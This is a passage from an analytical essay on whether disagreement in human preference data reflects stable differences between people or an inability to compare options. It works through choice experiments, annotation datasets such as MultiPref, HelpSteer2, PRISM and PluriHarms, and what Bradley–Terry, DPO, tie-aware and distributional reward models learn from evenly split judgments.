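If each of these people always takes the snack she ranks higher, their combined choices produce the observed 84%, 58% and 61%. The model then fits each person and fails only when we apply it to the average.

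Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8% violated simple scalability when Si treated the answers as one person's, but none did when Si allowed for a mixture of people who each obey it. With three options, such a mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality from random utility theory. Choice shares of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C would violate it. A model in which some pairs are harder to compare than others, but everyone has the same tastes, failed to explain 4% of the sets of three and 26% of the sets of five, even though it fits more randomly generated data than the mixture does.

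The result shows that differences between people are enough to explain the totals. It doesn't show that each of the 31 obeyed the model, which one answer per pair could not establish. A second task in Clithero's experiment helps, because it asked the same people ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times to both questions. Nine of them always ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and the bar above M&M's, and six always did the reverse. So there was real disagreement about fruit and chocolate, and an analyst who saw only the totals could have mistaken it for indecision. (Ten identical answers could still come from habit, but that seems a stretch for snacks.)

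Si found much the same in judgments of which of two distorted pictures looked more like an original. The public data don't record who gave which answer, and the researchers who collected them had used a Bradley–Terry formula to give each picture a single similarity score. About 30% of sets of three pictures violated simple scalability, but only 0.1% violated the version that allows for different kinds of people.

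Pooling can also hide instability within people. In experiments on "preference reversals", more subjects choose the safer of two bets than put a higher price on it, and some researchers have inferred that people have no stable preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences can produce this gap between the totals if people differ and answer with some error. Using just the totals from two collections of 323 and 424 experiments, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% and 12% of cases, even under their strongest assumptions. The second collection also linked each person's choices to her own prices, and with those links they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. That test assumes that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, so some of the rejections may be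 due to the assumption.

### Moral dilemmas

Gambles and snacks are unlike the questions on which people most often feel torn. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Some participants had to name a patient, while others could also answer "flip a coin". The researchers turned several theories of indecision into statistical models. In one kind of model, people flip the coin when the patients seem about equally deserving. In another, which unlike the first resembles a preferential gap, they flip it when the reasons for each patient conflict.

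They fitted the models both to individuals and to groups, and different models fitted different individuals best. A single model fitted to everyone's answers therefore describes an average decision-maker, whose reasons for flipping the coin may not match any real person's. Unlike with headsets, some people may also choose the coin with complete conviction, because many think a lottery is the fair way to divide something that cannot be shared. Making one patient a slightly better candidate and asking again would help separate people who see a tie from the rest, but a firm believer in lotteries might keep flipping the coin, just as someone with a gap would.

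If the survey had kept only forced answers and pooled them, it would have recorded the share of people who favoured each patient. It would have counted people as favouring one patient even if they felt conflicted, saw a tie or believed in a fair lottery.

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead gave participants the same kidney dilemmas in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial dilemmas, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the dilemma difficult or took longer to answer. Someone who chose at random in every session would have changed far more often, so most answers were not fresh random choices. But participants had no third answer to choose, so the experiment could not separate convictions from habits. Even the changes would disappear in pooled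 data, because switches to one patient can cancel out switches to the other.

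## Annotation datasets: how much disagreement is stable

An *annotator*, someone who labels data, usually reads two chatbot replies once and marks one. Annotators may split over a pair because they have opposite preferences or because they could not decide. To tell which, a researcher needs each annotator's separate answers, some repeated questions and a way for annotators to decline the choice. Datasets usually lack at least one of these.

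### What the datasets record

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverging Preferences* that earlier public preference datasets either had a single annotator or merged several annotators' labels into one. They published the separate labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two other datasets also link answers to individual people. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and *PluriHarms* (2026) contains American annotators' ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are.

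A few smaller studies asked people about the same material more than once. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged the same replies in two formats. Boerstler and colleagues repeated their kidney dilemmas over ten sessions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people over three to five sessions.

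| Dataset or study | What people answer | Way to avoid choosing | Same person asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Which reply is better, and whether slightly or significantly | Tie | No |
| HelpSteer2 | A score from 1 to 5 for each reply | Equal scores | No |
| PRISM | A score from 1 to 100 for each reply | Equal scores | Only by accident |
| PluriHarms | A harm score from 0 to 100 for each request | Equal scores | Only about similar requests |
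| Dsouza and Kovatchev | A choice between two replies, and a score for each | "None" | Yes, in a different format |
| Boerstler and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues | Which of two patients should get a kidney | No | Yes, in the same format |

None of these datasets has a separate answer for "cannot compare". In MultiPref, an annotator who can't decide between two replies can call a tie, but so can one who finds them equally good. Rating scales are worse, because a pair of scores can't show that the annotator was unable to compare the replies. If she gives one reply a 4 for its accuracy and the other a 3 despite its clearer explanation, her scores record a preference for the first, whether or not she could weigh accuracy against clarity.

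Only the kidney studies allow a clean calculation of how much disagreement is stable, because participants answered some questions more than once. But they had to choose one of the two patients and couldn't call a tie. In MultiPref, annotators comparing chatbot replies could call a tie, but they didn't judge the same pair twice. So we can't estimate stable disagreement and count ties for the same questions.

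### Why annotators split over replies

In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between those scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They call preferences *diverging* when annotators disagree about which reply is better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge.

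To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause, and agreed moderately well. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
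| Response style | Verbosity (length and detail) | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity (how expert a reader the reply assumes) | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
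| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. That seems plausible for the largest category. In one example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply goes through the factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Readers could easily have firm and opposite preferences between the two replies.

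But the researchers developed the taxonomy by reading the replies, so it describes how the replies differ and can't show what an annotator was thinking. Two annotators might both have found the long reply more useful and the short one more pleasant to read, been unable to weigh one advantage against the other, and picked differently. Labels from different people, however many, can't show whether any one annotator had this difficulty.

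The definition of diverging preferences also excludes some of the pairs that annotators are most likely to be unable to compare. A torn annotator may well call a tie or mark one reply as slightly better, and if everyone does that, the pair is excluded. The strongest evidence for real disagreement is that in about 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, different annotators significantly preferred different replies. People with such strong opposing preferences probably aren't all undecided. Some may still disagree only because they read the request differently, even if their tastes are identical, since about a fifth of diverging pairs involve a vague request.

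### Reward models pick a side

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. For each model, they then averaged the predicted probability that the higher-scored reply would win.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
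|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators' preferences diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models are about as confident on pairs that divided people as on pairs where nobody opposed the majority. Training on every label lowers their confidence overall but hardly helps them distinguish the two types. A model with one score per reply could have represented an even split by giving both replies the same score, but when Zhang and colleagues used a small difference in scores to detect diverging preferences, this did slightly worse than guessing. The models do lose some confidence on ties, so they seem to have learned more about when people see no difference than about when people disagree.

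Language models, often used as judges in place of human evaluators, showed the same pattern. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of high-agreement pairs, but only 43% of shared ties.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this by training reward models to predict a spread of scores for each reply. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at identifying diverging pairs, while ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The gain is modest, and it still can't help with gaps, because the models learn the spread from labels that don't record its cause.

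### How much of a split is stable

Boerstler and colleagues' second study, of 82 people, reports enough to calculate persistent disagreement, though they don't do so themselves. For each repeated pair of patients, they give the share of answers that went to each patient. They also give the mean and standard deviation of people's *stability*, the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often.

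If *s* is a person's stability, two answers drawn at random from her record differ with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). The average of this probability across people is 2(*m* − *m*² − *d*²), where *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of stability. For the first controversial pair, *m* is 0.858 and *d* is 0.141, so the average is 20.4%. That figure includes draws that pick the same answer twice. Excluding them, with 20 answers per record, multiplies it by 20/19, which gives 21.5%. Two different people disagree with probability 2 × 0.632 × 0.368, or 46.5%. Under the formula from Saravanan and colleagues, persistent disagreement is twice the difference between 46.5% and 21.5%, or 0.50.

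| Controversial pair | Split of answers | Two people disagree | Same person disagrees with herself | Persistent disagreement τ | Stable share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 / 37 | 46.5% | 21.5% | 0.50 | 54% |
| 2 | 53 / 47 | 49.8% | 20.4% | 0.59 | 59% |
| 3 | 72 / 28 | 40.4% | 18.0% | 0.45 | 56% |

A little more than half of the variation in these answers comes from stable differences between people, and the rest comes from people answering differently on different occasions. On the three uncontroversial pairs, both rates of disagreement are below 2%, so the answers hardly vary.

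The calculation assumes that everyone answered each question 20 times, twice in each of ten sessions. Some people missed sessions. If everyone had answered each question only ten times, τ would be 0.48, 0.57 and 0.43. The calculation also assumes that a person's answers are independent apart from her lasting tendency to choose one patient. If people remembered and repeated earlier answers, τ would be too high, though Boerstler and colleagues switched the patients' positions and reordered their features to make earlier answers harder to remember. If people changed their minds lastingly during the two weeks, τ would be too low.

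Undecided people are the bigger problem. If they flipped a fair coin each time, the non-binary share could be anywhere from zero to about 43%, 41% and 36% for the three pairs. These upper limits are twice the rate at which people contradict themselves. Undecided people who always favoured, say, the patient with more dependents would add to the stable disagreement. The result therefore shows that most of the split persists, but not that firm preferences cause it.

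These dilemmas are also very different from a comparison of two chatbot replies. Dsouza and Kovatchev's study is closer, because it used 720 pairs of replies from a well-known Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair. Each student chose between the two replies and, at a different time, scored each reply on its own. When choosing, they answered "None" 20% of the time.

Two students gave the same answer (A, B or "None") for 59% of pairs when they chose directly, and for 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out preferences from the scores they gave. A student's choice matched her own scores for only 60% of pairs. At face value, students agreed with themselves hardly more than with each other, and almost none of the disagreement was stable.

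That would be premature, because doubling the difference works for identical questions with two answers. These questions had three answers, and their format changed in between, which can lower a person's agreement with herself even if her tastes are fixed. On kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the students agreed with themselves somewhat more (0.50) than with each other (0.38 and 0.40).

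Outright reversals were also rare. A student preferred one reply in one format and the other reply in the other format for 12% of pairs. In a further 28%, she had a preference in one format and none in the other. This is what we'd expect from people who are close to indifferent, and also from people with gaps, and "None" covers both. (Equal scores on a five-point scale will also hide many slight preferences.)

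Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the pairs of replies that caused strong disagreement in one format and those that caused it in the other. This measure is rough because each pair had only two annotators, but it counts against the idea that certain pairs are hard to compare whatever the format.

Other work has found more stability. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels by source: the items, the annotators and the interactions between annotators. In its case study, disagreement came mainly from annotators' stable tendencies and from pairs of annotators who consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. Ambiguous items alone could not explain it. The stable tendencies could be preferences, habits or particular readings of the instructions.

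### Ratings that change for no obvious reason

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations reflect no preference at all. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They compare the ratings that the same annotator gave to similar prompts, and count a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differ by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms are inconsistent.

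The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. A robustness check in the same paper gives 55%, using the same similarity cut-off on a much larger pool of pairs. The measure is also based only on the similarity of the prompts, not the replies. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent in the smaller pool, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and it is not inconsistent to score two different replies differently.

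In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same, and the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave the same friendly answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sort the 44 cases as follows:

- 25 *non-attitudes*, where the annotator seems to have no preference to report.
- 14 *constructed preferences*, where she forms a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
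- 4 *measurement artifacts*, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeats the prompt.
- 1 genuine but unsettled attitude.

They sorted the cases by the content of each exchange, reasoning, for example, that nobody has a stable view about greetings. They acknowledge that another researcher might sort some cases differently. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

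The second group looks most like a conflict between values, but its scores don't show that annotators were unable to compare two options, because each score rates a single reply. One annotator scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Someone who sees both sides and can't weigh them might well answer like this. But an annotator who becomes stricter between sessions can also change all her scores, without changing how she ranks any two replies.

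PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar ones, three of which they judged to be equivalent. On those three, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, annotators scored the reworded version 15 points lower on average, which suggests that many of them didn't consider the two requests equivalent.

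### What filtering removes

According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues use a different measure. They group the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divide the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance they would expect in a random set of her ratings of the same size. They regard the half of annotators with the lower ratios as more consistent, and this half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

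So the mean ratings of the two halves differ by 13.2 points. If both halves contributed the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators and takes their majority vote. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed their label when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

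A more basic problem is that the measure compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose one annotator rates a mild question about self-harm at 20 and a dangerous one at 90, while another rates both at 95. The first has more variance within the theme, but both may have firm views, and the first is arguably paying closer attention. This could also explain part of the link between "consistency" and harsh ratings (a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the mean rating), since people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful have ratings that vary little. The result is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but weak evidence that the excluded annotators had no preferences.

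Even a sound measure based on repeated questions would be risky to use as a filter. Dropping everyone who answers the same question differently removes undecided people who choose at random but keeps undecided people who answer out of habit. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting only non-attitudes and interpreting constructed preferences with caution, but their own sorting required a lot of judgment to tell the two apart.

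### Gap, no opinion or carelessness

By the definition used here, someone with no opinion about two options usually has a gap in their preferences. It may be one that a minute's thought would close, like the tentative incompleteness Sen describes. A careless annotator, by contrast, may have a clear preference and mark the wrong box.

Careless errors can be common. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 items, explained their labels and later reviewed them. They found errors in their own labels on 37.6% of the items. The rate for chatbot replies may be quite different, because these items were chosen for having split earlier annotators, and because questions of logic have clearer right answers than questions of taste. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every split label as a sign of deep disagreement.

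Inattention doesn't explain all of the instability. Keswani and colleagues kept only people who had passed all the attention checks, and they still changed 6–20% of their answers on average. Answers were most stable when one of the eight features favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly divided. People who took more features into account were also less stable. We'd expect these patterns if conflicting considerations left people unable to compare the patients, but also if people had complete preferences, found the two patients nearly equal and made small errors.

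Some people in that study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Relying on fewer features makes choices easier. It could mean either that a person has decided what matters to her or that she has found a way to finish sooner.

Interviews can reveal uncertainty that people's answers don't show. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds, while explaining their reasons, about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Four said they needed more information to reach a firm judgment.

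The usual terms for describing annotation don't account well for annotators who can't decide. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from people's different beliefs and experiences. An annotator who can't decide fits neither category. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) does list annotators' uncertainty alongside genuine disagreement as a source of variation, but a label alone doesn't show which of the two produced it.

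Stricter instructions can remove both disagreement and the inability to compare options from the labels. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers who wanted high agreement on violence in television put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. Telling annotators to put accuracy before fluency, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for some tasks, similarly gives everyone the same rule for ranking options they couldn't otherwise compare. The labels then agree, but they reflect the rule and may be weak evidence of anyone's preferences.

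Ghafouri and colleagues also propose adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Estimating the average persistent disagreement would also require a second annotator for each repeated item, which would cost another $250. With 500 repeated items, the standard error of τ would be about 0.06 at best, and larger if only a few annotators did all the labeling.

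## What each training objective does with a split

Most preference datasets contain neither repeated questions nor a "cannot compare" answer, so what a model learns from an evenly split question depends on its *training objective*, the formula whose value training optimizes. Among the graduates, better-paid law (A+) beats law (A) every time, and philosophy (B) wins half the time against either. A divided population and an undecided, coin-flipping one both produce these frequencies, so an objective that uses only isolated choices gives the same result for both. But different objectives produce very different models from the same frequencies. The calculations for the graduates below apply published formulas to a case that the papers don't discuss.

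### Imitation keeps the frequencies

A language model first learns by imitation. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a share *p* of the choices reported in the training text are "law", and the model gives "law" a probability *q*. The average loss is

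−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

Its slope, −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the best predictor gives each answer its true frequency. For the graduates these are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. A developer who samples the model's answers will see certainty about the salary and even odds on everything else, which looks like a preferential gap whichever population wrote the text. (A real model has limited data on any one choice and will only come close.)

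Some developers fine-tune a model only on the winning replies. Suppose they draw the three pairs of careers equally often. Out of three comparisons, A+ wins 1.5 on average, B wins 1 and A wins 0.5, so a model that imitates the winners recommends A+ 50% of the time, B 33% and A 17%. It favours philosophy over plain law by two to one, although people split evenly between them, and it sometimes recommends the lower salary, although everyone prefers the higher one. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove a general version of the second fault in *Preference learning made easy*. They show that imitating winners can fall short of the best achievable *win rate*, which is how often people prefer a model's replies to a rival's.

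### One score per option puts philosophy in the middle

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model as a Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. If *r* is an option's score, the model predicts

P(*x*, *y*) = σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Score differences add up, so the win rates for two pairs determine the win rate for the third. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, if X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, X has to beat Z about 78% of the time. The graduates split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, so A and A+ would get the same score, although people always choose A+ over A.

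No scores fit, so the question is what the fitting procedure settles for. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the closest distribution that a Bradley–Terry model can produce. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the calculation for the graduates is short:

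1. By symmetry, give B the score 0, A+ the score *s* and A the score −*s*.
2. The log-likelihood of the data is then proportional to log σ(2*s*) + log σ(*s*) + log σ(−*s*).
3. Its slope is zero when σ(*s*) + σ(2*s*) = 3/2. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A+ in its two comparisons, and the right side is the number it really has.
4. The solution is *s* ≈ 0.76.

The model therefore predicts that A+ beats A 82% of the time, A+ beats B 68% of the time and A beats B 32% of the time. It ranks philosophy between the two law offers. None of the undecided graduates rank it there, and neither does anyone in the divided population, where half put philosophy first and half put it last. Someone who ran the sweetening test on this reward model would find that philosophy beats plain law but loses to better-paid law, and would conclude that there was no gap.

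The order of the scores follows from a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). If pairs are drawn evenly, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by *Borda count*, their average chance of beating another option. For the graduates, that is 75% for A+ (law with the higher salary), 50% for B (philosophy) and 25% for A (plain law). Philosophy ranks above plain law because half the graduates choose it over either law option, while none choose plain law over law with the higher salary.

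The scores depend on how often the developer asked about each pair. If the data contain ten times as many comparisons of A+ with A as of each other pair, the predicted share choosing A+ over B rises from 68% to 84%. If they contain a tenth as many, it falls to 54%, and the predicted share choosing the higher salary, A+ over A, is only 58%. If the data contain no comparisons of A+ with A, all three scores are equal, and the model predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if people were indifferent.

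*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) estimated Borda counts for 1,519 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. For 306 of them, even the ranking of the answers could change depending on how often each answer appeared as an alternative.

A model that takes both options as input and predicts the winner doesn't have to use scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting the full distribution of comparisons recovers the true choice frequencies if the model is flexible enough. This removes the invented ranking, but the developer only gets back the original frequencies of 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

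### From scores to recommendations

When the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, a penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point. The best possible result has a known form:

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives reply *y*, π_ref(*y*) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model was evenly split between better-paid law and philosophy, the trained model chooses better-paid law with probability σ(0.76/β), which is 68% when β = 1 and over 99.9% when β = 0.1. With the smaller β, a model trained on the choices of an evenly split population almost always recommends law at the higher salary and philosophy at the lower one.

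*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, but it relies on the same relation between scores and probabilities. If a share γ of people prefer the first reply in a pair, and we consider that pair alone, the ideal DPO model multiplies its starting odds on the first reply by

(γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β),

a formula used by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. An even split gives a factor of 1, so the odds don't move. If the starting model recommended law nine times out of ten, it will still do so after training on any number of evenly split answers, and a user might take for a considered opinion what is only left over from the earlier stage. If habit tips an undecided population to 53% for law, a model with β = 0.1 that started at even odds will recommend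 law 77% of the time.

Suppose 51% of people choose law over philosophy at either salary. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will then always pick A over B, A+ over B and A+ over A. This is a complete ranking, and the other 49% have no effect on the model's choices.

If the true split is exactly even, chance decides which side gets a narrow majority, since a sample of 1,000 answers will rarely contain exactly 500 of each. If different people answer the questions about each salary, there are four about equally likely results. Three of them are complete rankings. In the fourth, law beats philosophy, philosophy beats better-paid law, and better-paid law beats law, so the model's choices form a cycle that is not in any firm graduate's preferences.

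| Method | A+ over A | A+ over B | A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Imitating choices | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Imitating winning replies | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| Predictions of the Bradley–Terry model | 82% | 68% | 32% |
| Language model trained on its scores, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Likeliest answer, if 51% favour law at either salary | 100% | 100% | 100% |

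At least one way of optimising for winning doesn't force a ranking. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Zhang and Ranganath treat as a game, the model competes against an opponent that is also trying to win. Plain law is a bad move because it loses to better-paid law and gains nothing against philosophy. Any mixture of better-paid law and philosophy is an equilibrium, since the two split evenly. The solution therefore drops the option that everybody ranks below another, but doesn't rank the remaining two. In practice, a penalty for moving away from the starting model would keep the mixture close to that model's proportions. The divided population leads to the same solution as the undecided one, so the missing ranking is still no evidence that anyone is unable to compare the options.

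### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, noise in a single annotator's judgment, and different criteria applied to different parts of the data. Paul's love of philosophy and the coin an undecided graduate flips are both hidden context. Covering both with one definition makes it easier to prove theorems about what a reward model does with them, but detecting hidden context doesn't reveal which kind is present.

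Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each option. This can repair the Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose each option's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution, with these values:

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law (A+) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Philosophy (B) | 0 | 10 |
| Law (A) | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Better-paid law then almost always beats law, and it beats philosophy 52% of the time. Widening philosophy's spread further brings that figure as close to 50% as we like. But this fit makes philosophy's value very uncertain and law's almost certain, even though the graduates disagree only about how the two compare and are no more divided about philosophy than about law. Giving law the wide spread instead would fail, because the values of the two law options are drawn independently, so the lower-paid one would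 often come out ahead.

In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on combined data from annotators who judged which reply was more helpful and others who judged which was less harmful. Their method detected the conflict between the two aims. Treating a wide spread as a reason for caution also made the model much less likely to favour replies to "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training, which is useful for safety. The spread came from the different instructions and didn't require any annotator to be torn between helpfulness and harmlessness, although an annotator who was torn might well produce a similar spread.

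Later work has generalized such models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of such a model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also fits a scale to preference data but does not assume that the scale measures annotators' noise, because disagreement may reflect vague tasks or legitimate differences. Similarly, a wide spread should not be assumed to show a gap.

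### Reward models that allow ties

A tie button can distinguish an undecided population from a divided one, so one might expect a reward model trained on ties to learn the difference. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967 by assuming that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below some threshold. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In both models, a tie is most likely when the two options' scores are equal and becomes rare as they move apart.

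Chen and colleagues built both versions into DPO. Training on a tie pushes the two options' scores together, which is right for indifference but a problem for a gap, because a person who can't rank law against philosophy at either salary still prefers the higher salary.

Suppose everyone in the undecided population presses "neither" for both comparisons with philosophy and picks A+ over A. Chen and colleagues set Davidson's model so that equally good options tie half the time. The best fit then again places philosophy between the two salaries, with A+ about 1.5 above it and A about 1.5 below. For A+ against philosophy, the model predicts that 46% of people will choose A+, 10% will choose philosophy and 43% will call a tie, but in the data everyone calls a tie.

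Rao and Kupper's more flexible model can fit these answers with one rise in salary, but not with two. In a noise-free version with a threshold of 1, A, B and A+ can have scores of 0, 0.75 and 1.5. The two salaries then differ by more than the threshold, while philosophy is within it of both, so the model gets all three answers right. If there is a second rise, A++, which people also reliably prefer to A+, each rise must be worth more than 1. A++ is then more than 2 above A, and philosophy cannot be within 1 of both, so the model cannot fit a graduate who presses "neither" at all three salaries. Testing two successive rises could therefore help to separate people with gaps from people who only fail to notice small differences, the case Rao and Kupper had in mind.

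Their threshold is also a single number for the whole dataset. A pair of replies that nobody can compare and a pair that firmly divides people may have equally close scores, and the model must then predict the same share of ties for both. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points towards a remedy. It interprets Davidson's model as having a separate "gate" for ties and lets other information about the options enter both the gate and the rest of the model. Such a model could learn that certain topics lead to ties for reasons other than close scores.

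The training data are a more basic obstacle, because the ties were near-equal by design and no annotator reported being unable to choose. For translation, Chen and colleagues paired the two translations of each sentence with the closest automatic quality scores. For summaries, they chose the pairs that an earlier DPO model scored most alike. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at their tasks, but the versions of DPO that allow for ties largely avoided the loss. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3, a family of open language models, discarded pairs of similar replies.

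*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley–Terry model to ties and says that datasets in which people mark ties themselves could significantly improve such models. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also extends Bradley–Terry to ties. It calls win, loss and tie "ternary preferences", and none of these three answers means "cannot compare".

### Models for different types of people

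Instead of adding answers, a developer can stop assuming that everybody shares one set of scores. Shirali and colleagues give each type of person a separate reward function. A single Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the mixture of types, even if each type's choices fit such a model.

Their example is about the length of summaries, with three equally common types:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
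|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons against each, so DPO favours it. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". For a population that couldn't weigh brevity against detail, medium might be a harmless compromise. In this population, it gives two thirds of people something they like much less than their favourite. Either population could produce the same 50.3% in pooled forced choices. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general problem that, when people differ, the standard method gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

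Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no method can learn which option has the highest average reward. They also prove that a broad class of estimators, which includes most practical methods, can't recover how much rewards vary between people. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses a related limit, that aggregated comparisons don't determine the full set of people's rankings. Two answers from the same person are enough to estimate the variation in rewards, given a preference model such as Bradley–Terry. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how often one person makes both of two given choices. If each person is asked to choose between law and philosophy twice, the probability of choosing law both times is 1/2 in the divided population and 1/4 in the undecided one.

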